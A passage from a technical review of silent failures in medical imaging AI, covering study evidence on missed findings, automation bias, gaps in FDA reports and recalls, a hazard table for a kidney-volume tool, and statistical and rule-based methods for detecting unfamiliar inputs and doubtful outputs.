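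Equipment faults can produce such images too. *2 X-ray systems recalled over mechanical, software defects* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a Siemens system that could fail to flip an image automatically or process an image from the previous patient. The recall covered only five units, so it is evidence that these inputs exist but not that they are common.

The tests covered one network, which is no longer freely available, and other designs may respond differently. The test images came from carefully selected collections, so ordinary hospital images could cause larger errors.

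### A chest X-ray product at four hospitals

*Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested hChestXR, a product with European certification, on chest X-rays from 940 adults at three Turkish hospitals and one in Bulgaria. The product looks for seven findings and draws a box around each one it detects. Radiologists determined the right answers from a CT scan taken within two weeks of the X-ray, or within two days for conditions that change quickly. They counted a finding only if it was also visible on the X-ray.

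The product missed 158 of 698 visible findings, and 487 of its 1,027 positive results were false. Sensitivity ranged from 64% for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) to 91% for fractures. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, sensitivity ranged from 43% to 86% across hospitals, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The positive predictive value for consolidation ranged from 7% to 72%. Much of this gap must come from how common consolidation was, since 4.7% of patients had it at one hospital and 27.8% at another. Basar and colleagues do not attribute the differences to particular scanners or protocols, because the study could not separate these causes. Some of the apparent errors may be disagreements about what is visible on an X-ray.

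Conditions may be harder in daily use than in the study. The researchers excluded 68 patients whose images were incomplete or technically inadequate, but a hospital that runs the product automatically would send it many such images.

Children are a likely source of unfamiliar images because few products exist for them. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for trying an adult product on 958 X-rays of children aged 2 to 14. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* tested classifiers for an enlarged heart that were trained on four collections of adult X-rays. Among healthy children under 11, false positives were more frequent at younger ages (correlation −0.928). Matching the contrast of the children's images to the adult images did not help. A likely reason for the false positives is that a young child's heart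 normally takes up more of the chest than an adult's.

*Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, a 2026 review, includes a study by Shin of adult-trained software that looks for four lung conditions. Its AUROC in children was excellent, between 0.973 and 0.996. Yet in children aged two or younger, it found only half the cases of pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. An average over all the children would have hidden this problem. Lowering the software's threshold from 15% to 11% raised the share it found to 60%.

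### How a wrong output reaches the patient

An error harms a patient only if it changes what somebody does. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, divide the path to harm into five stages: a weakness in the data or design, a wrong output, a person's response to that output, a changed decision, and the harm itself. At each stage someone may still stop the error.

A missed finding can pass through these stages without leaving a trace. Basar and colleagues show the X-ray of a 58-year-old woman under observation for bladder cancer, who had back and chest pain. The product correctly marked a consolidation in her right lung but missed a visible nodule in the left. Had a doctor relied on it, a possible spread of the cancer might have gone without investigation. Nothing in the output would have prompted a second look at the left lung. (The study used old scans, so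 the miss did not affect her care.)

A wrong volume can change treatment directly. Suppose a clinic offers a drug to patients whose kidneys exceed a certain volume, and a CT scan stops 3 cm above the lower end of a kidney that is 11 cm long. If the kidney is roughly an ellipsoid, the missing end contains about 18% of it, so a 160 ml kidney would measure 131 ml. Both volumes are believable, and a patient near the limit could miss out on the drug.

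In radiotherapy, a misplaced outline can direct radiation into healthy tissue or leave part of a tumour untreated. Woodland and colleagues report that an earlier liver network by Anderson and colleagues produced clinically acceptable outlines for 96% of the test images. The two poor results came from a patient with fluid in the abdomen and one with a stent, a tube that holds a duct or blood vessel open, neither of which appeared in the training images. Clinicians normally check and correct these outlines before treatment, but they get little practice in finding mistakes when the network is nearly always right.

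Delay also harms patients. If software puts urgent scans first, a scan with a bleed it missed waits behind the scans it flagged. False alarms can also cause delay, because a clinician has to redraw an outline that a check has wrongly rejected. Woodland and colleagues cite research that links delays from manual outlining to lower survival.

### When readers accept a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong answer. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation published in October 2026, residents (doctors training as specialists) rated breast images on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, and chose how to manage each patient. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, residents who had chosen the correct rating changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. The reverse,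 a wrong rating with the right management, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. A hospital that reviewed only the ratings would therefore miss many of the harmful decisions.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a July 2026 study by Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial product that marked suspicious areas. The 60 cases analyzed included 40 cancers, 14 of which the product missed. For these 14, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Eye tracking also recorded fewer fixations per second with AI, 0.44 instead of 0.47, but this change seems too small to explain the missed cancers.

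Surprisingly, the readers raised fewer false alarms with AI than without it on the 14 normal cases where the product had marked something, as their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The product attached a suspicion score to each mark. In one published example, the three false marks had scores of only 10% to 35%, which may have reassured the readers. This was a pilot study in which the product was wrong in 28 of 60 cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

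False AI marks misled inexperienced readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in the blood vessels). With a false mark, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, down from 63.3%. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63.3%.

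The effect was smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of radiography. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points. By these figures, the AI would improve average accuracy even if it were right in only 30% of cases. That is a fair argument for using it, but patients whose images are unfamiliar to the AI may not share the benefit, because its wrong answers are concentrated among them.

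*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the 2023 mammography experiment mentioned earlier, in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong. A network that works well until an unfamiliar image arrives puts its users in much the same position, though real products may make errors at a different rate.

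Showing clinicians why an AI reached its answer may not protect them from its errors. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a deliberately biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations drawn on the images did not significantly reduce that loss.

### What reports and recalls leave out

In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023 for a set of 823 devices with AI functions. Two products, one that identifies microbes and one that measures blood glucose, accounted for 594 of the reports, and neither reads medical images. Every report lacked the location of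 the event and 32% lacked the date, so no one could use them to detect that a network had begun to fail at one hospital after a change of scanner.

One of the reports does involve images. In January 2019 a patient had a negative result from HeartFlow, a service that assesses the heart's arteries from a CT scan. The error came to light because the patient later developed serious chest pain and had another CT scan, which showed that the result had been wrong. HeartFlow investigated and blamed an analyst's mistake, not the software.

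A failure is reported only if somebody discovers that the output was wrong, connects the error with the device and regards it as a malfunction. When a failure is silent, usually nobody discovers the error. Deciding whether an error is a malfunction is also difficult when the output is a probability. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. This is not evidence of a malfunction, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the device predicts 80% for each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is clearly malfunctioning, but no single patient's case would show this.

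Many errors may go unreported. Basar and colleagues found that one product missed 158 visible findings in 940 patients. The FDA's database held 943 reports for hundreds of products over 14 years. These counts measure different things, and many of the missed findings would have done no harm because a radiologist also reads the X-ray. But a small number of reports is very weak evidence that errors are rare.

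Recalls have a similar gap. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found recalls for 43 of 903 AI devices, including 30 of the 692 in radiology. Half the recalls came within 458 days of authorisation. The most common problems were with how people used the devices (12 devices), the software (11) and the output (10). *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) counted 182 recalls for 60 of 950 devices, and 109 of those recalls were for diagnostic or measurement errors. Some recalls concern the delivery of images, not their interpretation. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* mentions scans that software lost or sent to multiple patients.

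Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. But a recall requires a defect that the manufacturer can identify and correct. A network that fails on patients with a stent may be working as its developers built it, so the manufacturer may never recall it.

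An audit avoids some of these problems because reviewers look for errors without waiting for a complaint. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe an audit of a language model that advised on primary care in 16 Kenyan clinics. Reviewers found harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and in 67 cases it had reached the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure, so the amount of bad advice was a poor guide to the harm. Neither study involved medical images, and Sebin and Karaman Sebin know of no reliable estimate of how often AI errors injure patients.

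### A hazard table for a kidney-volume tool

With so little data on harm, a hospital has to rank hazards partly by judgement. Engineers commonly rate each possible failure for frequency, severity and difficulty of detection, then multiply the ratings. The table applies this method to an imaginary tool that measures kidneys on CT scans and sends only the volumes to the doctor. Its developers trained it on scans of adults with healthy kidneys who had received a contrast agent, a liquid that makes organs stand out.

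Each rating runs from 1 to 5, where 5 means very frequent, very severe or almost impossible to detect. The ratings are illustrative, and a hospital should replace them with its own, for example by checking a few hundred of its recent scans for cropping and missing contrast.

| Input | Likely error | Frequency | Severity | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reconstruction method | All volumes a few per cent too high | 5 | 2 | 5 | 50 |
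| Scan stops inside a kidney | Volume too low | 3 | 4 | 4 | 48 |
| Large cysts | Mask leaves out the cysts | 4 | 4 | 3 | 48 |
| No contrast agent | Uneven edges, volume slightly wrong | 4 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| Another patient's scan | Correct volume for the wrong person | 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Flipped image | Left and right volumes exchanged | 1 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| One kidney removed | Bowel or spleen measured as a kidney | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
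| Kidneys fused into one | Bridge between the halves missing | 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Young child | Kidney partly missed | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Head scan | A small, meaningless volume | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The head scan is the most unfamiliar image in the table but comes last, because a kidney volume in a report on the head is obviously wrong. The new reconstruction method comes first. No single result looks odd, but if a patient's kidneys measure a few per cent larger than at the last scan, the patient may appear to be getting worse when only the software has changed.

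It is safer to deal with every hazard of severity 5 first, whatever its product, and then work down the list. The ratings only rank hazards, so a product of 50 does not mean twice the risk of 25. Multiplying them also places the flipped image below the missing contrast agent, even though swapped kidney volumes could lead a surgeon to remove the better kidney.

The difficulty-of-detection rating depends on how the hospital uses the tool. If a radiologist sees every mask on top of its scan, the rating for a scan that stops inside a kidney might fall from 4 to 2, which halves its product to 24. It should not fall to 1, because readers in the experiments often accepted wrong answers. If the scan belongs to another patient, the rating would stay at 5, because the mask still fits the image. To catch that error, somebody has to compare the scan with the patient's earlier images or medical record.

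## Detecting unfamiliar images and doubtful outputs with statistics

A program can catch some of the hazards in the kidney table before the network runs, without reading the pixels. Scanners save images in a standard format called DICOM, which stores a header alongside the pixel values. The header has fields for the type of scanner, the body part, the patient's age, the distance between slices, the contrast agent and the reconstruction method. A filter for the kidney tool could accept a scan only if the header shows a CT, an adult patient and a contrast agent. The filter takes milliseconds and needs no access to the neural network, so a hospital can put one in front of any product it buys.

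However, headers are often incomplete or wrong. Some fields are optional, and others come from the protocol the radiographer picked from a menu, so an abdominal scan made with the chest protocol may be labeled "chest". The header also doesn't show where a scan stops. Multiplying the number of slices by the distance between them gives the scan's length, which helps a little because a scan 8 cm long can hardly contain a whole 11 cm kidney.

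An image-type filter checks the pixels instead, usually with a small classifier that recognises the expected body part and view. It takes a fraction of a second per image but requires collecting labelled examples. It can catch mislabelled scans, which do occur. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025) lists routing errors that send scans of other body regions to lung software among common failures. But the filter is itself a neural network, so it can also fail silently.

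### Softmax probability and entropy

The simplest score from the network itself is the probability of the class it chose, the maximum softmax probability. Entropy uses the probabilities of all K classes:

H = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_K log p_K) / log K

The normalised entropy of a network's class probabilities is 0 when one class has a probability of 1, and 1 when all classes are equally probable. For two classes, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.08, and 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47. Entropy and maximum probability always rank images in the same order when there are two classes, but they can rank them differently when there are three. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give an entropy of 0.63, while 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give 0.95, although the maximum probability is 0.5 in both cases. Both scores take almost no computing time, but they require the network's probabilities,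 which a commercial product may not output.

In segmentation, every voxel has its own probabilities, and millions of them must be combined into one score. Averaging hides small errors. In a scan of 26 million voxels, 400 voxels with the highest possible entropy raise the average entropy by only 0.000015. The average also depends on the size of the organ, because predictions tend to be uncertain along edges and a large organ has more edge.

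In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) tried several alternatives to the plain average, such as ignoring a band around the edge or using only the least confident small block of the scan. The plain average was usually among the worst. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, helped on most datasets. It was trained to predict the Dice score from five simple features, including the number of separate pieces in the mask. But it failed badly on prostate scans, perhaps because it was trained on only 26 cases.

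To compare scores, Zenk and colleagues used the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). They ranked the n test cases from most to least confident and computed the average error of the first case, the first two, the first three and so on. The AURC is the average of these n numbers:

AURC = (1/n) × Σ_k (r_1 + … + r_k) / k

Here r_k is the error of the case ranked k-th, such as 1 minus its Dice score, and lower values are better. For four masks with errors of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72, the AURC is 0.335 in the ideal order. Swapping the last two raises it only to 0.336, but swapping the first two raises it to 0.435, because a poor mask now has the highest confidence. A rank correlation would change by the same amount for either swap. The AURC also falls when the network makes fewer errors, so it reflects both the network's accuracy and how well the confidence score ranks the cases.

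Bungert and colleagues used the same measure to compare nine scores on four classification tasks. They left some clinics, image collections or lesion types out of training and used them as the unfamiliar images. The table shows the AURC in per cent for four of the scores, averaged over three runs. Dropout switches off random units in the network and averages the softmax over repeated passes. ConfidNet is an extra network trained to estimate how reliable the classifier's answers are, and the method of DeVries and Taylor trains the classifier to output its own confidence.

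| Test images | Maximum softmax | Softmax with dropout | ConfidNet | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, familiar | 15.3 | 14.9 | 15.1 | 14.7 |
| Chest X-rays, other collections | 23.1 | 22.1 | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Skin lesions, familiar | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Skin lesions, new types | 49.3 | 49.3 | 51.1 | 45.5 |
| Cells under a microscope, familiar | 13.3 | 12.6 | 21.9 | 12.9 |
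| Cells under a microscope, new batches | 32.4 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 51.4 |
| Lung nodules on CT, familiar | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Lung nodules on CT, new types | 12.1 | 11.5 | 15.7 | 20.2 |

No score was reliable across all the tasks. The method of DeVries and Taylor had the lowest AURC of these four on familiar lung nodules and the highest on unfamiliar ones. Dropout was the best overall, but only slightly better than the plain softmax. It made the ranking worse for chest X-rays that the researchers had darkened and better for those they had brightened. For new types of skin lesion, every score left an average error near 50%, so a hospital could not have made that classifier safe by choosing a different score.

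Softmax confidence can even be higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations. When it answered "grasper" on familiar images, its average confidence was 79%. On images of robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs, its average confidence in "grasper" was 94%. The features of these images lay mostly near those of real graspers. Scores based on the classifier's outputs had an average AUROC of 0.34 for detecting the robotic instruments, which is worse than chance.

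### Disagreement among several networks

Suppose developers train five networks for the same task, each from different random starting values. On images like the training images, the networks tend to produce similar masks because training pushed them all towards the same answers. On other images, training did not push them to agree, so large differences between their masks suggest that the masks may be wrong.

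One way to measure the disagreement is to average the Dice score over every pair of masks. Five networks give ten pairs. If four networks match one another with a Dice of 0.95 and each matches the fifth with 0.60, the average is 0.81. To score a single organ, one can find the share of networks whose label differs from the majority label at each voxel, then average this share over the organ's mask. If four of five networks label a voxel "kidney", the disagreement there is 0.2.

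Someone with only the final mask cannot compute either measure, since both need the output of each network. Most of the extra computing time goes into training. In *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), Hémon, Boussot and colleagues trained networks to outline 126 structures on CT, MRI and cone-beam CT (the type of CT built into radiotherapy machines). One 3D network took about nine days to train on a single graphics processor, so five took about 45 days of processor time. Outlining a whole-body CT took 14.8 seconds with one network and 54.5 with five. Many developers already have an ensemble because they train five networks, each on a different four-fifths of the data, to estimate accuracy.

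Some substitutes take less computation because they need only one network. Dropout can produce several different masks from the same scan if the developers trained the network with it and the user can switch it on. Test-time augmentation runs the network on flipped or otherwise altered copies of the scan and compares the results, so it can work with a product that accepts images and returns masks.

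Zenk and colleagues compared these methods on six datasets of brain tumours, hearts, prostates, lung lesions from Covid-19 and kidney tumours, training 25 networks for each. Five of the datasets included a shift, such as a new scanner, another hospital or artificial artefacts. The average pairwise Dice among five networks gave the best results overall, often close to an ideal ranking, and the same measure with dropout was a close second. The average entropy of a single network was clearly better than a random ranking only for hearts and prostates. On the Covid-19 and kidney data, the ensemble's AURC was more than 0.1 lower than that of the single network with entropy, which means that the average Dice of the accepted masks, taken over all thresholds, was more than 0.1 higher.

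A score built from Dice could have an unfair advantage when Dice also defines the errors, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a measure based on the distance between surfaces, and the ranking changed little.

Hémon and colleagues tested disagreement on 247 CT and 253 MRI scans from a collection they had not used for training. They counted a structure as a failure if its Dice score was below 0.7. The table shows the AUROC for detecting failures in two kinds of network. The 2.5D network uses five neighbouring slices to label the middle one, and the 3D network processes whole blocks.

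| Score | CT, 2.5D | CT, 3D | MRI, 2.5D | MRI, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among five networks | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Disagreement between a 2.5D and a 3D network | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Entropy of one network | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Size of the structure (smaller is more suspect) | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

For the 3D network, distrusting small structures worked better than using entropy. Disagreement reflects much more than size, though. Among structures of similar volume, its AUROC was still 0.89–0.95, while that of size fell to 0.57–0.70.

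Reviewing the 20% of structures with the most disagreement caught 75% of the failures of the 2.5D network and 81% of those of the 3D network. For the 3D network, a reviewer would check about 5,100 structures and find failures in about 2,700, or roughly half. About 600 failures would remain among the 20,500 unreviewed structures.

The 3D network missed another 88 structures entirely, and the 2.5D network missed another 75. All of these failures were silent, because the disagreement score is an average over a structure's mask, and a missing structure has no mask and so gets no score. They made up fewer than 3% of all failures.

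Some of the counted failures may not be real errors. Hémon and colleagues suspect that parts of the reference masks came from TotalSegmentator, the organ-outlining program, in which case their own networks would score lower for outlining an organ differently than TotalSegmentator does. They also had no independent data for testing a threshold and did not test the scores on cone-beam CT.

Some tasks may not need an ensemble. Le, Tran and Le (2026), in *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets*, tested a way to detect failures using a single network that outlines brain tumours. The method replaces the mean and standard deviation of each feature with values from a training scan, then checks how much the mask changes. A large change suggests that the mask depends heavily on the general look of the scan, and such masks are more likely to be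 wrong. They trained networks on two collections of scans and tested each network on both, counting the worst 20% of masks as failures.

The average AUROC over the four combinations was 0.84 for entropy, 0.86 for test-time augmentation, 0.87 for an ensemble of three networks and 0.89 for the new method combined with entropy. In the speed comparison, a version of the new method with one training scan took 0.72 seconds per case and the ensemble took 1.06. The evidence that the combined method is better than ensembles is weak, because Le and colleagues chose it using the same data they tested it on. In the largest test, on 357 scans from the other collection, the ensemble scored 0.899 and the combined method 0.895. In one of the two tests on familiar data, entropy alone scored 0.91, higher than the ensemble's 0.85.

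All measures of disagreement miss errors that the masks share. Zenk and colleagues show a kidney scan on which the networks outlined an additional kidney and masses outside the kidneys. The networks agreed on the wrong region, so the score was high and the failure was silent. Training more networks on the same images may not help, because they can all learn the same mistake.

### Distance from the training images

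Instead of looking at the output, one can measure how far the features of a new image lie from those of the training images. Ordinary distance is a poor measure because features tend to vary together. The Mahalanobis distance D takes this into account:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new image's list of features, μ is the average of these lists over the training images, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together.

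Suppose there are only two features, each with a mean of 10 and a variance of 4, and their covariance is 3.6. In the training images, the features then tend to be high together or low together. One new image has the values 13 and 13, and another has 13 and 7. Both are an ordinary distance of 4.2 from the mean. For the first image, D² is (4·3² − 2·3.6·3·3 + 4·3²) / 3.04 = 2.4. For the second, the middle term changes sign and D² is 45. The second image is much more unusual because one feature is high while the other is low, although neither value is remarkable by itself.

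González and colleagues applied this method to the Covid-19 network described earlier. They took the features from the middle of the network, averaged neighbouring values until fewer than 10,000 remained, and estimated μ and Σ from the training scans. The method needs access to the network's internal features and one-time access to the training images, but no retraining. With 10,000 features, computing Σ took just over a minute and computing each distance took 0.05 seconds. With 20,000 features, computing Σ took almost two hours.

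At a threshold that accepted 95% of the training scans, the distance accepted only 4% of the scans from the two unfamiliar lung collections, while the other six scores accepted between 77% and 90%. The distance also accepted 7% of scans from the spleen collection and none from the colon collection. Artificial artefacts such as blur and noise were harder to detect, and 45% of those scans were accepted.

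The published error rates imply that the distance also rejected about 14% of the familiar test scans, and about three quarters of them in a network of another design. Both figures are well above the 5% expected from the threshold. A threshold set on the training scans may be too strict, because a network's features can fit those scans more closely than new scans of the same kind. In some tests, the distance could barely separate familiar from unfamiliar scans when it was computed from features in the first or last layers.

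The formula works best if the features follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, which they may not. Woodland and colleagues therefore also tried the distance to the k-th nearest training image, which does not assume any particular distribution. On their liver networks, it did much better than the Mahalanobis distance when both used the raw or averaged features. The Mahalanobis distance improved when they first compressed the features with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The nearest-neighbour method must store the features of every training image, while the Mahalanobis distance needs only μ and Σ.

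OpenMIBOOD is the broadest comparison of such methods for classifiers. Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 scores on 14 datasets built around three tasks: finding dividing cells in tissue, recognising surgical instruments and detecting Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI. For unfamiliar images of a related kind, such as another type of tumour, the average AUROC was 0.53 for the maximum softmax, 0.72 for the nearest-neighbour distance and 0.79 for the Mahalanobis distance at the last layer before the output. Combining the Mahalanobis distances from many layers gave 0.96.

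The last figure makes the method look better than it is. The method sets each layer's weight using examples of unfamiliar images, which a hospital may not have. The score also depended largely on changes in how the image looked. It separated the tissue images almost perfectly when both the tumour type and the scanner were new, but did much worse on a new tumour type from the same laboratory and scanner.

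Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan found a similar pattern with a network that outlines lung cancer on CT. It marked at least one tumour in almost 90% of scans from patients with other conditions or none. The Mahalanobis distance separated abdominal scans from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.99, but the AUROC was only 0.87 for chest scans of patients with blood clots in the lungs. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar scans also accepted 45% of these chest scans.

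They did better by training a random forest on the same features, with examples of unfamiliar scans included. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 for the scans with clots and accepted 15% of them. When they left these scans out of training and used only the other unfamiliar types, the AUROC was 0.91, still higher than the Mahalanobis distance's. According to the researchers, as few as 20 unfamiliar examples are enough for good results, so a hospital that knows which kinds of unfamiliar scans it is likely to see has good reason to collect some.

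### Comparison with labelled reference cases

The scores so far flag suspicious cases. Other methods predict the quality of the mask, using scans that experts have already outlined. A direct approach is to train a second network to predict the Dice score from a scan and its mask. In the comparison by Zenk and colleagues, this often came third, after the two versions of pairwise Dice, but it did worse on the Covid-19 and prostate data. It requires no access to the first network, but it requires many masks of varying quality, and the second network can also fail on unfamiliar scans.

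Reverse classification accuracy treats the new scan and its predicted mask as if they were a correct example, builds a simple segmentation method from this one example, and tests the method on the reference scans. If the predicted mask is good, the method should work on at least one reference scan. If the mask wrongly includes half the spleen, the method will probably make the same mistake on every reference scan, and comparing its results with the experts' masks will reveal the error.

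Joham and colleagues tested a version that uses registration instead of the simple method. A program stretches and shifts the new scan until it lines up with a reference scan, applies the same changes to the predicted mask, and computes that mask's Dice score against the expert's mask of the reference scan. It repeats this for every reference scan and takes the highest score as the predicted quality, so scores of 0.55, 0.62 and 0.58 give a predicted quality of 0.62. The method needs only the new scan and its predicted mask, so it suits a closed product, but the hospital must keep the reference scans and register each new scan to all of them. Registration can also fail silently, and a correct mask of unusual anatomy could get a low score if no reference patient has similar anatomy.

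Joham and colleagues proposed two scores that avoid registration. Both use the Mahalanobis distance but take their features from outside the network, so they need no access to it. The first uses a few radiomic features (standard measurements computed from medical images) of the predicted mask's shape, such as its flatness and largest diameter, and compares them with those of correct masks. The second uses features that DINOv3, a foundation model (a general image network trained without labels), extracts from the scan with the mask drawn on it in orange. Once a developer has computed μ and Σ, the hospital doesn't need the reference scans.

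They tested the scores on 86 prostate scans from five new sites and 320 scans of the hippocampus, a small brain structure, from two new sites. They ranked the scans separately within each site, so that a score could not do well just by separating easy sites from hard ones. Averaged over the two organs, the AURC minus that of an ideal ranking, in hundredths, was 2.05 for reverse classification accuracy, 2.60 for the foundation-model score and 2.70 for the shape score, where lower is better. With so few scans, the gaps between the three methods could easily be due to chance. Disagreement among five networks was about as good as the two new scores, and better on the hippocampus.

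The mask mattered much more than the choice of foundation model. The figure for the prostate was 7.3 when DINOv3 received the whole scan without the mask, and 3.0 when the mask was drawn in and the features inside it were given more weight. The whole image mostly shows which site a scan comes from, while the mask shows whether the network found the prostate. Both organs have a fairly constant shape, however, so a shape score is likely to be less useful for tumours.

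### Unfamiliar and wrong are different properties

A score that measures how unfamiliar a scan is does not measure whether the network's output is correct. It would flag a scan from a new scanner even if the network outlined it perfectly, and it would pass a scan from the old scanner even if the network got the blurred edge of a tumour wrong.

Suppose a hospital makes 900 scans with its old scanner and 100 with a new one, and the network is wrong on 27 of the old scanner's images and 10 of the new scanner's. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of 1, flags exactly the 100 new scans, so it catches only 10 of the 37 errors and raises 90 false alarms. Most of the errors are on images from the old scanner, even though the network is more than three times as likely to fail on an image from the new one.

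This happens with real scans too. The Mahalanobis distance used by González and colleagues flagged many unfamiliar lung scans for which the network had produced good masks, and missed familiar scans on which it had failed because the lesions were small or unusual. Among 100 patients from their own hospital, those with Covid-19 and those with other lung diseases received similar scores, although the masks were much worse for the second group. Zenk and colleagues tested the same distance on both tasks. It ranked first on most datasets at detecting unfamiliar scans, but was not among the best methods at detecting bad masks. Their kidney data came from a single collection with no deliberate shift, yet the network still failed on many of the scans.

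Benchmark results are therefore easy to misread. OpenMIBOOD counts every image from the original collection as familiar, even if the classifier gets it wrong, and the classifiers made quite a few errors on these images. Their F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and positive predictive value, were between 0.74 and 0.82. An AUROC of 0.96 on this benchmark doesn't measure how well a method detects those errors. Woodland and colleagues also use the term "out-of-distribution", but for any image with a Dice score below a threshold, usually 95%. Their AUROCs measure the detection of wrong outputs, so they can't be compared directly with OpenMIBOOD's, which measure the detection of unfamiliar images.

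Detecting unfamiliar images is still useful. When an image is far outside anything the developers tested, nobody knows how often the network is right, and a good-looking mask is weak evidence that the output is correct. If a lung network receives an abdominal scan, detecting that the scan is unfamiliar also detects that the output is wrong. Unfamiliarity is a less reliable sign of error when the change is milder, such as a new scanner or images from another hospital. Hospitals will meet these milder changes most often.

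### Which scores to use

For segmentation, disagreement among several networks has the best evidence, and a developer who has already trained five networks for other reasons should use it. A hospital with a closed product can try test-time augmentation, reverse classification accuracy or the shape score. The evidence for classification is less encouraging. The maximum softmax, preferably averaged over several runs with dropout, is a reasonable start, but only tests on the hospital's own errors can show whether it is good enough.

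Combining a check on the input with a check on the output makes sense because they catch different errors, but false alarms add up. If each check passes 90% of correct outputs and their false alarms are independent, only 81% of correct outputs pass both. A third check of the same kind would lower this to 73%. A header filter with clear rules adds few false alarms, so it should come first even if it catches few errors.

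For the imaginary kidney tool, the header filter may catch a new reconstruction method, the first hazard in the table. The header often includes the method's name, so a program can raise an alert the first time an unknown name appears. Comparing five networks could miss this hazard, because they could easily agree on masks that are slightly too large. Another patient's scan would still pass every check in this section.

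The scan that stops inside a kidney is harder to detect. The header may look normal, and the image resembles the training images almost everywhere. All five networks may outline the visible part of the kidney correctly, in which case they agree and their entropy is low. The mask runs right up to the last slice of the scan, which is suspicious, but none of these scores measures that directly.

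## Writing anatomical knowledge as rules a program can test

A scan that stops inside a kidney can pass every statistical score, but a simple program can catch it by checking whether the kidney's mask reaches the first or last slice. The program needs only the mask, so a hospital can add it to any product that returns masks.

Writing a rule like this takes five steps:

1. Choose a fact. Every kidney has an upper and a lower end.
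2. Turn the fact into something a program can measure, here the number of empty slices above and below the mask.
3. Set a limit. There must be at least one empty slice on each side.
4. State the exceptions. The rule does not suit the aorta or the back muscles, which continue beyond most scans.
5. Decide what happens when an output breaks the rule. The kidney tool could withhold the volume and alert the radiographer, who may be able to extend the scan while the patient is still on the table.

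Cropped organs are common. In a study of radiation dose, *Anatomy-Weighted CTDIvol from Routine CT Metadata*, Yamamoto (2026) found that 47 of 455 organ masks reached the edge of the scan. But the rule checks only that the slices above and below the mask are empty, so a mask of a single voxel could pass, as Krishnaswamy, Thiriveedhi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rule-based outlier detection of AI-generated anatomy segmentations*.

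### What a program can measure

Most anatomical rules use one of eight kinds of measurement. The limits in this table are only examples. For each rule, the last column gives a correct output that would break it.

| Knowledge | What the program measures | Example of a rule | Correct output that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence and number | Masks above a minimum size | Two kidneys | One kidney, because a surgeon removed the other |
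| Side | Position of a mask's centre, left or right | Spleen to the left of the liver | Organs in mirror image from birth |
| Connectedness | Number of separate pieces | One piece per organ | A spleen with a small second spleen beside it |
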